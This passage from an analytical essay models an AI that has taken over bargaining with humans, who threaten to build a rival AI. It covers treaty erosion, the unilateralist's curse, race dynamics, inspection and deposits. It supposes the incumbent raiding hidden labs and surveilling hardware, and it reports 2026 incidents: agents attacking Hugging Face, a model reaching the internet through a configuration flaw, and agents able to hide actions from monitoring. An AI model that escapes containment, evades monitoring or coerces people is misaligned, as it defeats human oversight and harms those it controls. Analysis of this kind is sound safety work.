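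### When the rival is too friendly

Suppose humans get better at alignment, and the rival now has a 70% chance of helping them, a 10% chance of joining the incumbent and a 20% chance of going its own way. Then

G = (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.66.

Humans with a treaty worth 0.5 would now do better to break it.

| Chance that the rival helps humans | G | Do humans build if badly treated (0.1)? | Do they build despite the treaty (0.5)? |
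|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.09 | No | No |
| 20% | 0.24 | Yes | No |
| 70% | 0.66 | Yes | Yes |

If a rival that doesn't help is equally likely to do either of the other two things, the threat and the promise both hold as long as the chance of help is between about 3% and 52%. This wide range includes the 23% chance of an aligned second AI in the earlier illustration. Better alignment methods strengthen the threat throughout, but the promise no longer holds once they raise the chance of help above about 52%.

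The incumbent could keep humans to their promise by offering them slightly more than 0.66, and would lose about 0.14 by doing so. It would lose about 0.16 by raiding, because a friendlier rival launched from a missed site would do it more damage. So humans might get a better treaty instead of a raid. But the incumbent would first have to learn that the rival had become friendlier, which humans can't safely show it. An incumbent that feared such a breakthrough might insist on banning alignment research, the research humans would most want to continue.

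### Wearing the treaty down

The treaty can also fail humans without anybody breaking it outright. Suppose the incumbent cuts what humans get by 0.02 a year, so that it falls from 0.50 to 0.26 after twelve years. Humans could call the first cut a breach and build a rival, but that would leave them with 0.24 instead of 0.48. Building a rival would also leave them worse off after each later cut, until what they get has fallen to 0.24.

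The more humans fear the rival, the more the incumbent can take from them without prompting them to build it. If they think building is worth 0.12, the incumbent can cut the treaty's value to them to just above 0.12. If they believe the grim odds, under which G is 0.09, it can take away everything the treaty gave them. The minimum it must leave them may also fall without any action on its part if humans go decades without building and lose the skills and machines to do it.

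The Lakota and their allies lost land in larger steps. In 1868 the United States promised them a reservation covering the western half of what is now South Dakota. The government took the Black Hills in 1877, after gold prospectors had moved in, and broke up much of the rest in 1889. By then the Lakota were too weak for another war to be a serious option.

Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, describes deals whose terms move the other way. One party can commit itself to the current agreement, while the other can break it. If the two waste nothing that they could have shared, the terms eventually become as good for the party that can break the deal as any such arrangement allows. Better terms later give it a reason to behave now, much as a pension discourages a clerk from stealing. This result gives humans no reason to expect rising terms, because nothing binds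 the incumbent to each year's agreement and frightened humans aren't tempted to build.

Humans might still protect themselves by being a little unpredictable. At the rate used here, the incumbent gains only 0.005 from each cut of 0.02, but it would lose 0.48 if a rival were launched. A cut is therefore not worthwhile for the incumbent if it raises the chance that somebody launches a rival in anger by more than about one percentage point.

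### Ten groups that could each build

Humans are unpredictable mainly because they don't act as one. Suppose ten groups have hidden chips, and each has an independent 5% chance of launching a rival despite the treaty. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this can happen even when every group wants what is best for everyone. Each person estimates how good or bad an action would be, and some estimates are too high. If anyone can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic. In 1859 many Australians could have imported wild rabbits, and one landowner, Thomas Austin, did, thinking a few of them could do little harm. They multiplied and stripped huge areas of farmland.

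In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, several people judge whether an action is a good idea, and the action is harmful by one standard deviation of their errors. Each person has about a 16% chance of thinking it is a good idea. With four people, there is about an even chance that somebody goes ahead.

In the same model, the 5% could come from errors in the ten groups' estimates of G. If the estimates scatter around the true value of 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.16, each group has about a 5% chance of thinking that building is worth more than the treaty's 0.5. If the incumbent cuts the treaty's 0.5 to 0.4, that chance rises to 16%, and the chance that at least one of the ten launches a rival rises to 82%. An incumbent that understood this would be much slower to cut the treaty than if it faced a single frightened government.

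The incumbent might also give up on the treaty. Even at 0.5, it would lose an expected 0.19 from a 40% chance of facing a rival, on top of the 0.1 it gives humans, compared with 0.116 from a raid. It would keep the treaty only if the chance of any launch were below about 3%, or about a third of 1% for each of the ten groups. So even if nine groups keep their promise, it could fail to protect any of them.

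The 40% figure depends on the groups making mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same alignment research, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance of a launch may be closer to 5%. They could also compare evidence, but only if they could find each other without the incumbent listening in.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require the groups to communicate. Each group should judge its estimate as if it were the most optimistic, because that is when its decision matters. In their example, each of two agents should act only if the benefit looks larger than about half a standard deviation. With four agents, the threshold rises to a full standard deviation. A crew in a hidden data centre could follow this rule by treating the silence of the other nine crews as evidence against launching, but it would have to know roughly how many others there were.

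*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice to hold back. Some people who acted alone were right when everybody else was wrong. A lone crew might likewise save humanity if the others wrongly believed the grim odds. But if ten groups can each launch, at least one is already very likely to do so when launching is a good idea. Getting all ten to hold back when it is a bad idea is much harder.

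### When everyone fears the same disaster

A group might launch even if it agrees with the others about the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two developers racing to build an AI that could ruin them both. If the AI turns out to be aligned, the first to deploy wins a prize and the other gets little or nothing. If it is misaligned, both suffer equally.

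Suppose the prize is worth 100, deploying costs 10, and there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs each developer 300. The developer that deploys can expect

(0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 300) − 10 = −110,

and the one that waits while the other deploys can expect −(0.5 × 300) = −150. Each would rather be first, by 40 points, although both would be better off if neither deployed. If the disaster costs 600 instead, the figures become −260 and −300, and the difference is still 40. The size of the disaster makes no difference because the developer that waits suffers it too. Tan calls the conditions under which developers deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region", and a worse disaster makes it larger.

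Fear can even make developers build sooner. If each developer thinks its own AI has a 50% chance of being aligned but the other's has only a 40% chance, waiting becomes worth −180 when disaster counts as a loss of 300, and each gains 70 by going first rather than waiting. When the loss is 600, the gain rises to 100. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium". Two conscientious developers could race to launch a rival AI that both fear, because each believes the other is careless.

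But the result depends on each developer assuming that the other will deploy if it doesn't. With the same numbers, a developer that is sure the other will wait gets 0 by waiting too, far better than −110. Tan acknowledges that a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon is more hopeful. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan argues that the RAND model describes developers who haven't started racing, while in his own model the race is already under way.

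Fear of a rival AI keeps a group to its promise not to build one only if the group's own restraint makes a rival less likely. Once the group believes that somebody else is about to launch one, it no longer expects keeping the promise to preserve the peace. Humans under a treaty could be in either position.

### What AI companies did in 2026

AI developers have already had to decide whether to hold back from something they fear. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause, but later that year it and OpenAI both paused some of their work.

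OpenAI did so first, after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It then resumed some smaller runs but kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

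Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development. Huamani and Chan (2026) pointed out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked. Competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump stood in the way of a joint slowdown.

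Later that month an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It had teams of agents look for ways out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days.

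Anthropic's pause is closer to the restraint that fear alone might produce. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay. Amodei wanted stronger safeguards first, and said he would extend the delay if they weren't ready by January. Smaller research projects continued, which would make up some of the lost time.

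Fear, or at least caution, made companies pause without a law or a treaty. But the pauses were short and covered only part of their work, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to restart. The companies may also have been protecting their reputations. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public just eleven days before its announcement.

The companies don't seem to think fear is enough to keep everyone to a promise not to build. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Amodei called for legal limits because nothing else would ensure that everybody complied. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI could surpass humans. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal, no new law had passed. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as an attempt to impose rules on smaller competitors that only giant companies could afford to follow.

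Humans who already lived under an AI's power would have more reason to hold back than these companies do. A company expects to make money from its next model, and probably expects the model to do roughly what its customers ask. If the company stops building, it gets nothing in return and may lose those customers to a competitor. Humans with a treaty would get something in return for not building, and they would have seen one AI take over the world. They also couldn't stop and restart a launch, as a company can with a training run.

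But they would have less to lose than a company if the incumbent treated them badly, and they would be working in secret. Companies can at least read their competitors' announcements, but a crew that heard nothing from the other hidden laboratories might assume the worst about them.

### Inspection

If G is 0.66 and the treaty is worth 0.5, fear of the rival won't keep humans to their promise, so the incumbent would want to check whether they are building one. It wouldn't have to catch every attempt. If humans who are caught end up with nothing, a 25% chance of being caught reduces the value of building from 0.66 to about 0.49, just below the treaty's 0.5.

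Humans should hope inspection never gets much better than that. If the incumbent broke the treaty and left them at 0.1, they would still build as long as the chance of being caught was below about 85%. Above that, they wouldn't build, and the incumbent would no longer face the threat that makes it keep the treaty. Ideally, inspectors would be good enough that a secret launch isn't worth the risk for well-treated people, but not good enough to find every hidden machine.

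Such limits would be hard to arrange. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could reassure other countries that it won't use powerful AI to destroy them. Those countries would have to check that the AI systems they knew about were harmless and that no secret ones existed. Ruling out secret systems might mean tracking large amounts of computing hardware across the country. If humans let the incumbent do that, it would learn where their hardware is and could use that knowledge to plan a raid.

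Inspection could also cause a panic near the end of a project. Tan expects it to calm a race while everyone is far from finishing. But a developer that learns a competitor is nearly ready may deploy an unsafe system rather than lose. The incumbent would also learn from inspections when to strike a half-built rival.

Checking has been difficult even when companies were willing and inspectors were friendly. In a pilot review in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its main safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations hadn't verified the repairs. Six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White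 House have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The incumbent would be very unlikely to accept an auditor chosen and paid by humans.

### Costly signs of restraint

Humans could also try to prove that they mean to keep their promise. People who planned to break it could also say they would keep it, so the proof would have to be an action that such people would be less willing to take.

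Humans can't show good faith simply by sacrificing resources. If they blew up a few of their own factories, people who secretly planned to launch a rival would do it too, because it would give them more time. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive country likewise has more reason than a peaceful one to make a reassuring sacrifice, since it has more to gain from keeping its enemies calm. The same objection applies to a sacrifice that the country makes every year, whatever it does later.

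A public oath is slightly better, because leaders who broke it might lose their jobs. But voters may not punish a leader for deceiving an enemy, especially if the deception succeeds. A new government, or a generation that had never seen the incumbent's takeover, might also fear a rival less than the people who signed the treaty did.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about deposits that a country loses only if it breaks its word. For example, a country could keep many of its chips abroad, where the host could seize or destroy them, and use them over the internet. Humans could do the same with chips in the incumbent's territory. Suppose the deposit is worth 0.2 to them. If they would lose it by building a rival, the value of building falls from 0.66 to 0.46, and they do better to keep the treaty. They would still build if the incumbent broke the treaty, since 0.46 is better than 0.1. The incumbent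 would also have reason to leave the deposit alone, because without it the treaty would be worth only 0.3 to humans.

However, a successful rival might recover the deposit for humans. If it did so in the 70% of cases where it helped them, they would expect to lose only 0.06 by building, and building would still be worth 0.6 to them. Patell and Guest suggest that whoever holds a deposit could destroy it at the first sign of an attack, but a powerful rival could soon make more chips. The deposit would have to be something that even a friendly superintelligence couldn't replace. For countries, Patell and Guest mention prized historical artefacts, while medieval rulers often handed over their own sons.
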